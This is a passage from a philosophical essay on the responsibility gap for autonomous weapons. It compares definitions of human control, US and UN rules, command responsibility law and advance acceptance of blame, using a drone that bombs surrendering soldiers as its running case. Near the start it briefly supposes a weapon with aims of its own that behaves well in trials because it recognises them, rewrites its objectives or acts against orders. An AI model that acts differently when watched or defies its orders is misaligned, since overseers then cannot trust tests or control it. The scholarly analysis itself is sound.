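In Himmelreich's version of the case, the drone mistakes the soldiers for legitimate targets, which is an error of belief. Roff's imagined rogue robots make an error of intent, and so does Sparrow's aircraft if it kills prisoners out of revenge. Himmelreich thinks his argument covers both kinds of error, because the commander takes the risk that the drone will go wrong in either way, and she can foresee that it might go wrong even if she doesn't know how.

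This is plausible about answerability, but blame is more difficult because errors of intent are harder to foresee in useful detail. Engineers can estimate how often the drone misreads raised arms by testing it on people with raised arms. They can't easily estimate how often it will take revenge unless they know what would provoke it, and a machine with aims of its own might behave well in a trial because it recognised the trial. We make a similar allowance for officers who command people. An officer should know which of his soldiers are bad at recognising uniforms, but he may have no way of knowing that one of them is planning a massacre.

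Miller would deny that a machine can make an error of intent in the full sense. He thinks AI systems have functional states, like those of the immune system, but no intentions, and that they pursue only ends that people programmed into them. If he is right, a drone that seems to take revenge is acting on badly specified objectives or on something it has learned, and engineers can at least look for both.

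If Miller is wrong, the first army whose weapon turned against its orders might have been unable to foresee it. But the robots Roff describes can rewrite their own objectives. An army that knows this also knows that tests of their present objectives may not show what they will do later, so its commanders would have little excuse for being surprised.

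## Other definitions of human control

Himmelreich thinks the commander controlled the risk of a wrongful bombing but not this particular bombing. This conclusion depends on his definition of control, robust tracking control, which requires the outcome to follow the order in all similar situations. Other definitions imply that she controlled the bombing itself, or that she controlled nothing that matters.

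We can compare the definitions by applying them to the same facts. The commander had read the test report and had no sign of a surrender. She could have kept the drone at base, and nobody else would have sent it. While the drone was out of contact, it mistook the surrendering soldiers for fighters and bombed them.

### Control without alternatives

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control with an example about a driving lesson. Sally's car has a second set of controls for the instructor. She turns right, and he does nothing. But if she had tried to go any other way, he would have taken over and made the car turn right. Sally has guidance control over the turn because she steers the car, but she lacks regulative control because she couldn't have made it go anywhere else.

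Fischer and Ravizza think moral responsibility requires only guidance control. If Sally deliberately steers right to hit a cyclist, she can hardly excuse herself by saying the car would have turned right anyway.

A person has guidance control over an act if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain that responding to reasons requires the ability to recognise moral reasons and to act on them. A person doesn't have to act on every reason to have guidance control. A burglar who ignores the reasons against burglary may still have it if he understands them and would have stayed at home if he had a strong enough reason. If he acted under hypnosis, he wouldn't have guidance control, because the process wouldn't be his own.

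For control over outcomes, Fischer and Ravizza also require that the outcome be sensitive to what the person does. Roughly, it would have been different if she had acted differently and no additional factor had intervened. In one of their cases, a missile is heading for Washington, and a woman can deflect it to a less crowded district but can't stop it from hitting the city. She has guidance control over which district it hits, but not over whether it hits Washington.

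By this test, the commander has guidance control over the bombing of this column. Her order came from her own deliberation, and she would have cancelled the mission if she had heard about the surrender. Without her order, the drone wouldn't have bombed these men. The test doesn't require the order to produce the same outcome every time, so she has control even though the drone would have missed them on most similar patrols. So the control premise is false even about the particular deaths.

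The test also deals with the deputy who would have sent the drone if the commander had refused. The deputy gave no order, so we ignore what he would have done, and the bombing is sensitive to the commander's order after all. Himmelreich needed a reason to ignore the deputy, and Fischer and Ravizza's is that control depends on how the outcome actually came about. It is less clear how the test would apply if both officers sent the order at once, since the deputy's order would then be part of what actually happened.

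For a person to have guidance control over an outcome, only her own act has to come from a process that responds to reasons. The events that follow can involve a falling brick or a missile's guidance system. So a commander can have guidance control over a bombing even if the drone's software produced it. The software is neither her own process nor responsive to moral reasons, which is a good reason to deny that she has guidance control over the drone's decision. A defender of the responsibility gap could add the condition that the chain of events must not pass through another agent's decision, but then someone who hires a killer would have no control over the murder.

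A better objection is that guidance control over outcomes is too easy to have. By this test, Lewis's letter of recommendation gave him guidance control over the deaths of people who would never have been born if he had not written it. Fischer and Ravizza can accept this because they treat knowledge as a separate condition, and Lewis could not have foreseen those deaths. But then who is responsible for what depends mostly on foresight. The commander is responsible for these men's deaths only if it is enough that she could foresee this kind of mistake, without foreseeing this particular one.

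Regulative control over the bombing would require both the power to prevent it and the power to bring it about. She could have prevented it by leaving the drone in its hangar. She did bring it about, but only by chance, as a weak golfer might hit a hole in one. If power has to be reliable, she had regulative control only over the risk. If the deputy had been ready to step in, she wouldn't have had even that control, but Sally's case suggests that this wouldn't excuse her.

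### Weapons that respond to moral reasons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), building on guidance control. They set two conditions:

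- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

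Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use "tracking" to mean that the weapon's behaviour follows moral reasons, whereas in Himmelreich's definition it means that the outcome follows the commander's order.

The soldiers' surrender was a decisive reason not to attack them. A drone that can't tell raised arms from aimed rifles can't respond to that reason, so it fails the tracking condition however carefully the commander words her order. It is less clear whether the condition fails if the drone usually recognises surrender and missed it this time because of glare. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a process can be responsive to reasons in general and still miss one, since otherwise no wrongdoer would have guidance control. If the tracking condition works the same way, this bombing could be under meaningful human control even though everyone involved wanted the drone to spare men who surrendered.

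The tracing condition depends on what people know. A commander who has read a good test report can meet it. But suppose she received only a reliability score. She knows where the drone will fly, and an engineer knows how it responds to a person with raised arms, but neither knows both. Perhaps neither understands enough to meet the condition, even though the army as a whole has all the information.

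The difference from Himmelreich's definition is clearest with an indiscriminate weapon. A commander might send a drone over a refugee camp, knowing that it bombs every group of people it finds. On Himmelreich's definition, she has control over whether civilians die, because they die if she gives the order and not otherwise. But the drone isn't under meaningful human control, because it doesn't respond to any reason for sparing people.

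The definition is much more plausible as a standard for which weapons armies should build and use than as a necessary condition for responsibility. If meaningful human control were necessary for responsibility, this commander would have an excuse that she would lose by sending a more discriminating drone, which can't be right. A person who sends a weapon can be fully to blame even if the weapon fails the standard.

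It is also unclear whose reasons the weapon should respond to. Suppose a commander orders her drone to take no prisoners, but its makers programmed it to follow the laws of war, so it won't fire. The drone responds to the right moral reasons, but she doesn't control it. Human control in this sense means that the weapon responds to reasons people have or ought to have, so the person giving the orders may not have control.

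Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, propose meaningful human control as a remedy for more than missing blame. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" who attend only to gaps in culpability, and they describe three other gaps:

- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own decisions because they relied on software they don't understand. Their example is a doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
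- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain a decision to the public, for example because private contractors wrote the software and outsiders can't easily examine their work.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use a system aren't aware of their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it.

The gap in moral accountability is a problem for Himmelreich because he mainly defends the commander's answerability. Families may be justified in demanding an explanation from her even if she has only a poor one to give. She can tell them why she sent the drone, but not why the software took their relatives for fighters if nobody can explain that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would therefore require meaningful human control of people and institutions as well as machines. For an army, this might mean training commanders to question test results and holding hearings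 where officers must explain their decisions to families.

### An order for each attack

Roff and Moyes's demand that a human order each attack implies that the commander, who ordered only a patrol, lacked control over the bombing.

Their demand has a basis in the law of war. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places duties on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", such as checking that the targets are military. If one order can cover a month of bombings across a province, the person giving it can check very little beforehand.

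How strict the demand is depends on what counts as one attack. An artillery barrage of 40 shells is normally a single attack, and nobody expects the officer to approve each shell. An army could stretch the definition to cover the whole patrol, and the commander's order would then satisfy the demand. Preventing this requires limits on how long an attack can last, how large an area it can cover and what kinds of target it can include.

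Even a strict rule doesn't guarantee control. If an officer has to approve a target every 20 seconds from a blurred image that the software has already labelled "hostile", he orders each attack but has little influence over whether the targets are legitimate. With a clear image and enough time, he may notice the raised arms. Approval also matters to the families, who otherwise have no one who considered these men and decided to attack them. Requiring approval is therefore a good demand to place on armies, but it is less convincing as a definition of the control that responsibility requires, because someone who lays mines beside a school is responsible for the children's deaths without ordering each explosion.

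### Acceptable risk instead of blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace the idea of a responsibility gap with the idea of a control gap. They say an agent has a control gap exactly when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to respond to moral reasons. A drone lacks this ability, so its makers should build it to behave as if it had it, for example by holding fire when soldiers surrender.

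Veluwenkamp and Hindriks consider the drone's control rather than the commander's. They hold that an agent has less control than it needs, which they call a control gap, exactly if it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A drone that often mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters may have a serious control gap over a trench but none when it hunts unmanned boats at sea, where nobody is likely to surrender to it.

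This second "exactly if" seems too strong. A drone could recognise every surrender and still expose people to an unacceptable risk because its bombs leave poison in the soil. That risk would not come from a failure to respond to moral reasons. But the connection with risk holds well enough for the surrendering soldiers, because the drone endangers them by failing to respond to their surrender.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think there is a duty to prevent or close control gaps. For machines, this duty falls on those they call enablers, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. They don't discuss where a commander belongs. In their scheme, regulators are responsible for whether and where people may use a machine, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. A commander makes a similar decision for a single mission, so she seems to share the duty. She can't improve a drone's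 software, but she can send the drone where its weaknesses matter less.

One proposal gives four ways to close control gaps: meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control and turning the artificial agent into a moral agent. On this view, an army could close a control gap without having a person watch each attack, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable.

This approach addresses the right question before a mission, but it is less helpful to the families afterwards, because they can ask the commander to explain even an acceptable risk.

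### The surrendering soldiers under each definition

| Definition | Did the commander control this bombing? | Did she control the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust tracking control (Himmelreich) | No, because on most similar patrols the drone would not have bombed this column | Yes |
| Guidance control (Fischer and Ravizza) | Yes, because the order was her own and the drone would not have bombed the column without it | Yes |
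| Regulative control (Fischer and Ravizza) | Only if an unreliable power to bring it about is enough | Yes, because she could have kept the drone at base |
| Meaningful human control (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Not if the drone can't recognise surrender; possibly if it usually can | The same answer, because the test concerns the whole system |
| An order for each attack (Roff and Moyes) | No, unless the whole patrol counts as one attack | The demand doesn't cover risks |
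| Control gaps (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks) | The question is about the drone's control, not hers | She shares the duty to keep it acceptable |

The control premise is therefore true on some definitions of control and false on others. But the responsibility gap argument also has a premise that people are responsible only for what they had enough control over, and "control" must mean the same thing in both premises. If control requires an order for each attack, the control premise is true, but a person who lays mines beside a school is responsible without having this kind of control. Meaningful human control has the same problem, since the commander who bombs the refugee camp is responsible without it. So does robust tracking control over the particular death, since Sparrow himself holds an officer responsible when a stray shell hits a house.

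People plausibly aren't responsible for what they do without guidance control, for example under hypnosis, but the commander has this kind of control. So none of these definitions makes both premises true for her. A defender of the argument would have to find another definition and explain why, under it, a commander who sends a drone isn't responsible but an officer who orders a barrage is.

### What official rules require

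The US military's current rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023). The directive requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

The directive doesn't require a person to order each attack. Before development begins, senior officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment in planning and using the weapon, so a commander may exercise at least some of that judgment before launch. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit her intentions, or stop or ask an operator for further input. These limits wouldn't have saved the surrendering soldiers, because the drone bombed them during its patrol and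 within the right region. A more relevant rule requires the weapon's design and the military's plans for using it to take account of risks to people and things that aren't targets.

The department's approach to risk resembles that of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks. The military has to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out its missions. Under the directive, this doesn't mean minimizing risk by never attacking. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three must do so again before use in the field. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The drone in our case would need approval, and would need it again if changes to its algorithms took it outside what the officials had approved. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military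 need.

Under the department's ethical principles for AI, which are part of the directive, its personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. The department therefore won't accept blaming the machine as an excuse, but the principles don't establish whether officers have enough control for it to be fair to blame them.

Writers were still debating the directive's definitions in July 2026, when Tan (2026) called for an update rather than an overhaul in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Other countries use different wording. Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulations among them, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

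Rules also matter only if people follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The office surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. Still, without monitoring, a commander may not learn that a system has become less reliable since it was tested.

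In 2019, the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to machines. Like the American principle, it sets a requirement for armies without defining the control needed to meet it.

The expert group produced a final report with "elements for an instrument" before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to use the report as the basis for a year of treaty negotiations. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous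 weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a majority can't impose one.

The states instead agreed on two more years of work, during which the expert group can also recommend the instrument's legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

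The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Under such a treaty, a commander couldn't lawfully send a drone that targets enemy soldiers, however rarely it made mistakes. A ban on targeting people wouldn't cover every wrongful death, though. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, was most likely searching for propane tanks.

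## Commanding soldiers and commanding machines

Armies already hold officers responsible for things that other people did. US Army policy, for example, makes commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. Himmelreich sees his argument about drones as a step towards the more general claim that superiors can be morally responsible "in virtue of being in command". If he is right, a commander who sends a drone can be morally responsible for what it does in much the same way as one who sends a platoon.

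But the claim could mean that a commander is responsible either because of the post she holds or because her post lets her give orders that affect what happens. Himmelreich's argument is about control, so it supports only the second reading.

### A platoon instead of a drone

Suppose the commander sends thirty soldiers to patrol the region and engage legitimate targets. They lose radio contact and come across the surrendering column, and one of them opens fire out of revenge. She couldn't predict the shooting or stop it, and the soldier acted for reasons of his own. Most of the grounds for the control premise therefore apply to her as well. (The exception is that a human being did decide on this attack, namely the soldier.)

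We would hardly say that an officer has no control over whether her soldiers kill people they shouldn't. She chooses the unit, the region and the rules for opening fire, and each choice affects how likely they are to shoot a prisoner. So a defender of the responsibility gap has to either excuse officers who command human soldiers too or explain why machines are different.

Michael Walzer wrote in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that justice in war ultimately requires "responsible men and women", a line that Himmelreich quotes. In that line, Walzer doesn't say that the responsible people must be the ones who fire.

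In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman uses a crime from the Iraq war to show how a soldier's superiors can also be to blame. An American soldier, Steven Green, left his checkpoint with three others. They raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but stayed on duty. Schieman thinks Green's guilt does not excuse his superiors, who would have been negligent even if he had killed nobody.

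Green's case supports blaming a commander who ignores clear signs that her drone can't identify legitimate targets. It is less useful for judging a careful commander, because Green's superiors had so many warnings.

Schieman also discusses Curtis LeMay, the general who directed the firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War. Robert McNamara, who helped plan the raids, recalled LeMay saying that they would all have been prosecuted as war criminals if the United States had lost. Schieman has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the bombardiers, who were in no position to judge whether burning a city was worth the deaths. LeMay was in that position, and he would hardly have been less responsible if robots had flown the aircraft. But LeMay ordered the destruction of the cities. The drone commander never ordered an attack on men who had surrendered, so her case is closer to that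 of the officer who sends the platoon.

In 2018 the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that we should think of military robots as collaborating with people, under those people's supervision and authority, rather than as acting independently. He compares a robot to a child who gardens because a parent suggested it, while the parent watches to see that the child does it properly. People likewise start a robot's mission, observe how it performs, and change its software or stop using it if they don't like the results. Nyholm concludes that they clearly bear significant responsibility for what it does.

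The comparison with a supervising parent fits a drone with a live video link better than one that is out of contact, because a parent who hands over the shears and leaves for the afternoon is no longer supervising. Nyholm's account therefore works for the drone that bombed the column only if responsibility can rest on decisions people made before launch, as Himmelreich argues.

### What soldiers can do and drones can't

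If a soldier shoots a prisoner despite good training and clear orders, the prisoner's family can blame him even if his commander did everything right. If a drone shoots the prisoner and everyone involved was careful, the family has nobody to blame. The commander is no less responsible for the drone than she would be for a soldier, since blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. But the analogy between commanding soldiers and commanding drones can't show that replacing a soldier with a drone leaves no gap in responsibility.

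A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order. If a commander orders her platoon to shoot everyone in a valley, some of the soldiers may refuse. A drone will carry out the order unless its makers have built in a limit that prevents it. The commander therefore has more control over whether people die when she gives the order to a drone than when she gives it to soldiers. This is a strong reason for the people in the valley to prefer soldiers, but it doesn't support the responsibility gap argument, which depends on the commander having less control over the drone.

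Soldiers also use judgement in carrying out lawful orders. Schieman points out that soldiers who lose contact can work out what to do from the situation and what they know of their commander's aims. An officer doesn't have to tell them to hold their fire if the enemy surrenders on a road she hadn't thought of. He contrasts them with Captor, an American undersea mine from the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. The navy said Captor could distinguish Soviet attack submarines from other ships by their sound. It could do little else, so commanders had to control the risk by deciding where and when to lay it.

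A drone on patrol is much more flexible than Captor, but its commander still has to plan before launch for situations she could leave a soldier to handle. Schieman concludes that such weapons require more foresight and competence from commanders. This seems right, and it counts against the control premise. An officer whose subordinate can't recognise a surrender has more reason to keep that subordinate away from places where enemies are likely to surrender.

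Soldiers can also report one another. Justin Watt, a private in Green's unit, pieced together what had happened from second-hand accounts and reported it, at considerable risk to his life. A drone may record an attack, but somebody has to watch the recording and decide to report it.

A defender of the gap could put more emphasis on the fact that commanders train their soldiers. An officer may spend months correcting how her platoon handles prisoners, while people she has never met determine most of what a drone does. She probably does have less influence over the drone. But officers sometimes command soldiers who joined them that morning, and we think they still have some control, because they can decide whether the new soldiers are ready for a mission that may involve taking prisoners.

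### Blame for holding a position

If commanders are responsible for everything their units do, people may blame a commander merely for the position she holds. This worry is greater with weapons that learn, because a senior officer may be easy to identify even when she had little influence over what the weapon learned.

Suppose an officer takes over a unit at noon. Her predecessor launched a drone at eleven, and at five past twelve it bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. She is in command when they die, but she has no radio link to the drone, so no order she could give would have made any difference. On Himmelreich's account, this means that her predecessor is responsible for the risk and she isn't.

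That seems to be the right verdict. The new officer may have to investigate, speak to the families on the unit's behalf and ground the other drones, because these duties come with her post. But she can't defend the decision to launch as her own, and it would be unfair to blame her for it.

Malfunctions raise a similar problem. In *Lethal Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) think that the commander is typically responsible for a robot's wrongful killings, even when the robot acts autonomously. But they doubt that this is fair when a malfunction or programming error causes the deaths. They mention a robotic gun in South Africa that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and injuring fourteen. If the officer in charge had no reason to distrust the gun, he isn't to blame merely because of his rank.

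The worry about position is therefore a good objection to holding commanders responsible because of their rank, and it shows that the US Army's rule is too strong if read as a rule about blame. It isn't an objection to holding a commander responsible for a risk she chose to take. But in practice, investigators can usually establish who was in charge more easily than who knew what, so an army that wants a quick answer may well confuse the two.

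### Command responsibility in law

The law holds superiors responsible for their subordinates under a doctrine called command responsibility or superior responsibility, which punishes superiors for failing to act. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita because he had not stopped his troops from committing atrocities in the Philippines. Schieman notes that the Yamashita standard covers what a commander should have known as well as what he knew.

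Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains a modern version of the doctrine. A court can convict a military commander of her forces' crimes under this article if their crimes result from her failure to control them properly and three further conditions hold:

- **Effective control:** the forces were under her effective command or authority. In the case of the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the trial judges took this to mean the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.
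- **Knowledge, or ignorance without a good excuse:** she knew that her forces were committing crimes or were about to, or she should have known.
- **Failure to act:** she didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

The court's appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, mainly because they rejected the finding that he had failed to take such measures. Article 28 is easier on civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

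Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that the doctrine doesn't apply to a commander's relationship with a drone, because effective control is control over people. The article otherwise seems to fit a commander who could have grounded the drone and should have read its test report, but did nothing. The Bemba judges listed signs of effective control, such as the power to promote, remove and discipline members of a force. Some lawyers reply that a commander can also replace an autonomous weapon, withdraw it or restrict where it operates. Spadaro answers that commanders can do this with any weapon, including a rifle, and that this doesn't make the weapon a subordinate.

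Spadaro adds that a commander could never punish the drone or hand it over to a prosecutor. If the drone counted as her subordinate, the law would give her duties she could not fulfil.

A more basic obstacle is that Article 28 makes superiors liable for crimes, and a crime normally requires a certain state of mind. The drone can kill people who have surrendered, but Spadaro thinks it can't form the intention that would make the killing a crime. The lawyers Buchan and Tsagourias think the killing itself should be enough. They point out that a superior can be liable even when the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro objects that excuses are exceptions for people who can normally commit crimes, and a machine can never commit one.

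The comparison with excuses is partly right. An officer who sends out a soldier she knows to be delusional seems guilty if he then shoots prisoners. But she did wrong by sending him, and we can say so without deciding whether he committed a crime. Similarly, the natural charge against the drone commander is about her own conduct.

The doctrine still covers the people around the drone. If an operator deliberately uses it to murder prisoners and his superior knowingly does nothing, a court can convict the superior. But if the operator didn't mean to kill anyone unlawfully, there may be no crime for the superior to answer for. Spadaro thinks this could often happen the first time a weapon goes wrong. Afterwards, both of them know about the problem, and the superior may have to ground the weapon until engineers have fixed it to avoid liability for later crimes.

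None of this refutes Himmelreich. Command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime because the court convicts the superior of that crime, but the families can ask the commander why she took the risk even if no one committed a crime.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Without Article 28, a prosecutor would have to charge the commander with a war crime of her own. The main difficulty would be her state of mind, because the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless a particular provision says otherwise. Spadaro reports that, according to the court's appeal judges, a person who doesn't aim at a result meets this requirement only if she is virtually certain that it will follow.

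A commander who knows of a 5 per cent chance that her drone will bomb the wrong people is far from virtually certain that it will, so she might be reckless without meeting the standard. A prosecutor could try charging a general over a hundred such patrols, since the general could be almost certain that at least one would go wrong. But any commander in a long war can be almost certain that some attack will go wrong, and a court seems unlikely to treat that certainty as an intention to commit a war crime.

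Some rules require a lesser degree of fault. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack, and the Red Cross commentary takes that word to include recklessness. But for attacks on people who have surrendered, the protocol requires the attacker to know that they are out of the fight, and the commander did not know that these men existed.

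Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, expects the problem to get worse as weapons get faster. Once people can no longer supervise a weapon effectively, it may be impossible to prove that anyone had the state of mind a crime requires. Saxon therefore wants the rules on state responsibility to supplement criminal trials. A state can violate its duty to take precautions in attack even if none of its officers is guilty of a crime. These rules could therefore give the families a legal claim, though it wouldn't tell them whether the commander acted well.

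There can therefore be a gap in legal responsibility even when someone is morally responsible. A commander who never opened the test report may be plainly to blame for the soldiers' deaths, yet a court might be unable to convict her of a war crime. If human soldiers had criminally killed the same people, what she "should have known" might have been enough to convict her.

States could change this by amending the Rome Statute or writing a new treaty. Spadaro opposes extending superior responsibility to machines because it would bring in a negligence standard that always made whoever was nominally in control liable, even without fault. That is a good objection to making someone liable for every malfunction, but it is weaker against a separate crime of negligently deploying a weapon, since the prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander failed to take reasonable care.

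### When the pilot decides little

The responsibility gap argument compares the drone with a human pilot who sees the surrendering soldiers and decides whether to fire. In 2019 Merel Ekelhof described how a real air strike can differ from this. In her example, an F-16 pilot is sent to attack a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other staff have planned the mission in detail and validated the target before take-off. The pilot flies within range, enters the coordinates and presses the release switch. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot never has to see the target.

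If the coordinates a pilot was given turn out to be those of a school, he may have very little to explain. Replacing him with software would not deprive the victims' families of anyone important to hold responsible. The responsibility gap argument is more persuasive about pilots who choose their own targets, but Ekelhof found that F-16 pilots don't normally decide on their own to attack a target.

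But somebody on the ground did choose the coordinates. The families of the surrendering soldiers can't find such a person, because nobody selected the column. Ekelhof's case shows that people often make the important decisions in an air strike far from the aircraft, but not that such a strike is the same as one in which no human chose the target.

Her case also raises what philosophers call the problem of many hands. Suppose the strike on the school went wrong because one analyst used an old map, another checked the coordinates but not the map's date, and a legal adviser relied on both. Each made a small, understandable mistake, and thirty children died. We may want to say that the targeting staff as a whole is responsible for the deaths, although it seems unfair to hold any one member responsible for so much.

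Better records wouldn't fully solve this problem, because we could know every detail and still not know how much to blame the second analyst. The problem differs from a responsibility gap because there is still a group to hold responsible. However, philosophers disagree about whether a group can be morally responsible, and an apology from the targeting staff might not matter to the parents.

*Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) describes the military hierarchy as a system that distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits their autonomy. An officer who has to approve the finished plan controls whether the strike goes ahead, even if she did none of the work. She can explain why she trusted the staff and what she checked. This gives the parents one person to question without implying that she made the analysts' mistakes.

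Wood (2024) goes further, arguing that in almost all cases one or more people will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows. He is probably right about the decision, but "everything" is too broad if it includes effects that no reasonable officer could have foreseen.

### Armies that judge their own officers

An officer can be responsible without anyone holding her accountable. Chomanski (2023) argues in *A Moral Bind?* that armies have little incentive to hold their own people accountable, so philosophers' proposals for assigning responsibility may fail in practice.

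His main example is an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to prevent an attack on its troops, but in September it called the strike a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of the law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and in December the defense secretary agreed.

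Chomanski thinks this fits a pattern. He cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which found that American military justice depended heavily on soldiers' own accounts. Commanders decided whether a case went to trial, although an investigation might call their own judgement into question. He doesn't expect much help from outside either, since voters and politicians know little about foreign policy and reporters often depend on officials for access.

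The people involved in the Kabul strike may have made a blameless mistake, so the strike doesn't prove that anyone escaped a punishment they deserved. But because the military was judging itself, outsiders have less reason to trust its conclusion. Chomanski's evidence is also mostly American.

Autonomous weapons could make the problem worse because an army could also blame a software error, a claim few outsiders can check. If it did so after the surrendering soldiers died, the commander would still owe their families an answer, but she might never have to give one.

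### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a person of high rank, such as a president or general, accept in advance the blame or praise for whatever autonomous robots do in a war, as a condition of holding office. They call this "blank check" responsibility. They agree with Sparrow that neither the programmers nor the machine can be responsible, and that merely assigning responsibility to the commander would be unfair. But they think the commander's informed and voluntary consent makes it fair, even if nothing else connects her to a particular killing.

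They expect the arrangement to make leaders careful. A general who would face punishment for a robot's crimes has good reason to make sure it behaves well. Nobody should deploy the robots if no one is willing to sign. They compare the general to a ship's captain, who accepted as part of the job that people may blame him for his officers' actions.

Consent can create obligations. If you promise to pay your brother's speeding fine, you owe the money. But your promise doesn't make you guilty of speeding, and a court that took away your licence instead of his would be punishing the wrong person. A general who signs can likewise take on a duty to explain, compensate or resign, but it is much harder to see how signing could make her deserve blame for a killing.

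Suppose the army pays a retired general to accept responsibility for all its drones, while serving officers choose the missions. He understands the terms and signs freely. If a drone bombs surrendering soldiers, their families can name him as the person responsible, and the contract may allow the army to punish him. But he can't tell them why anyone sent the drone. Champagne and Tonkens require consent to avoid scapegoating, but the general seems to be a scapegoat even though he consented.

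In their own version, the person who accepts responsibility also decides whether to deploy the robots. That makes the proposal much more plausible, but it also gives her the control over risk that Himmelreich describes. Her decision to deploy can then explain why she is responsible, whether or not she signed anything. Similarly, a captain has usually trained his officers and decided who keeps watch. If he came aboard a minute before the collision, he would hardly be to blame for it just because he had accepted the post.

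A signature is still useful because it identifies one person among the many involved. Someone who has acknowledged in writing that a weapon may attack the wrong people also can't later claim that this never occurred to her. But she can sign without knowing how likely such attacks are, and she may sign only because refusing would end her career.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a related proposal in 2022, which Chomanski discusses. Designers, developers and the people who deploy a weapon would accept responsibility for its unpredictable effects as well as its intended ones. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit. To make it fair, they want weapons whose workings people can interpret, decision makers who understand them, regular ethical audits, and a process for identifying and correcting mistakes.

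These safeguards matter a great deal, because an officer who understands the weapon and can refuse to use it is far better placed to answer for what it does than one who has only signed a form. Chomanski doubts that armies would enforce them, and suggests that Champagne and Tonkens's proposal faces similar difficulties. If officers rarely face consequences after a strike like the one in Kabul, they risk little by accepting responsibility in advance, and doing so may not make them more careful.

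Taddeo and Blanchard also limit the moral gambit to non-lethal uses of autonomous weapons. Even if an army adopted all their safeguards, their proposal wouldn't allow the commander to accept responsibility in advance for a drone that might kill the surrendering soldiers.
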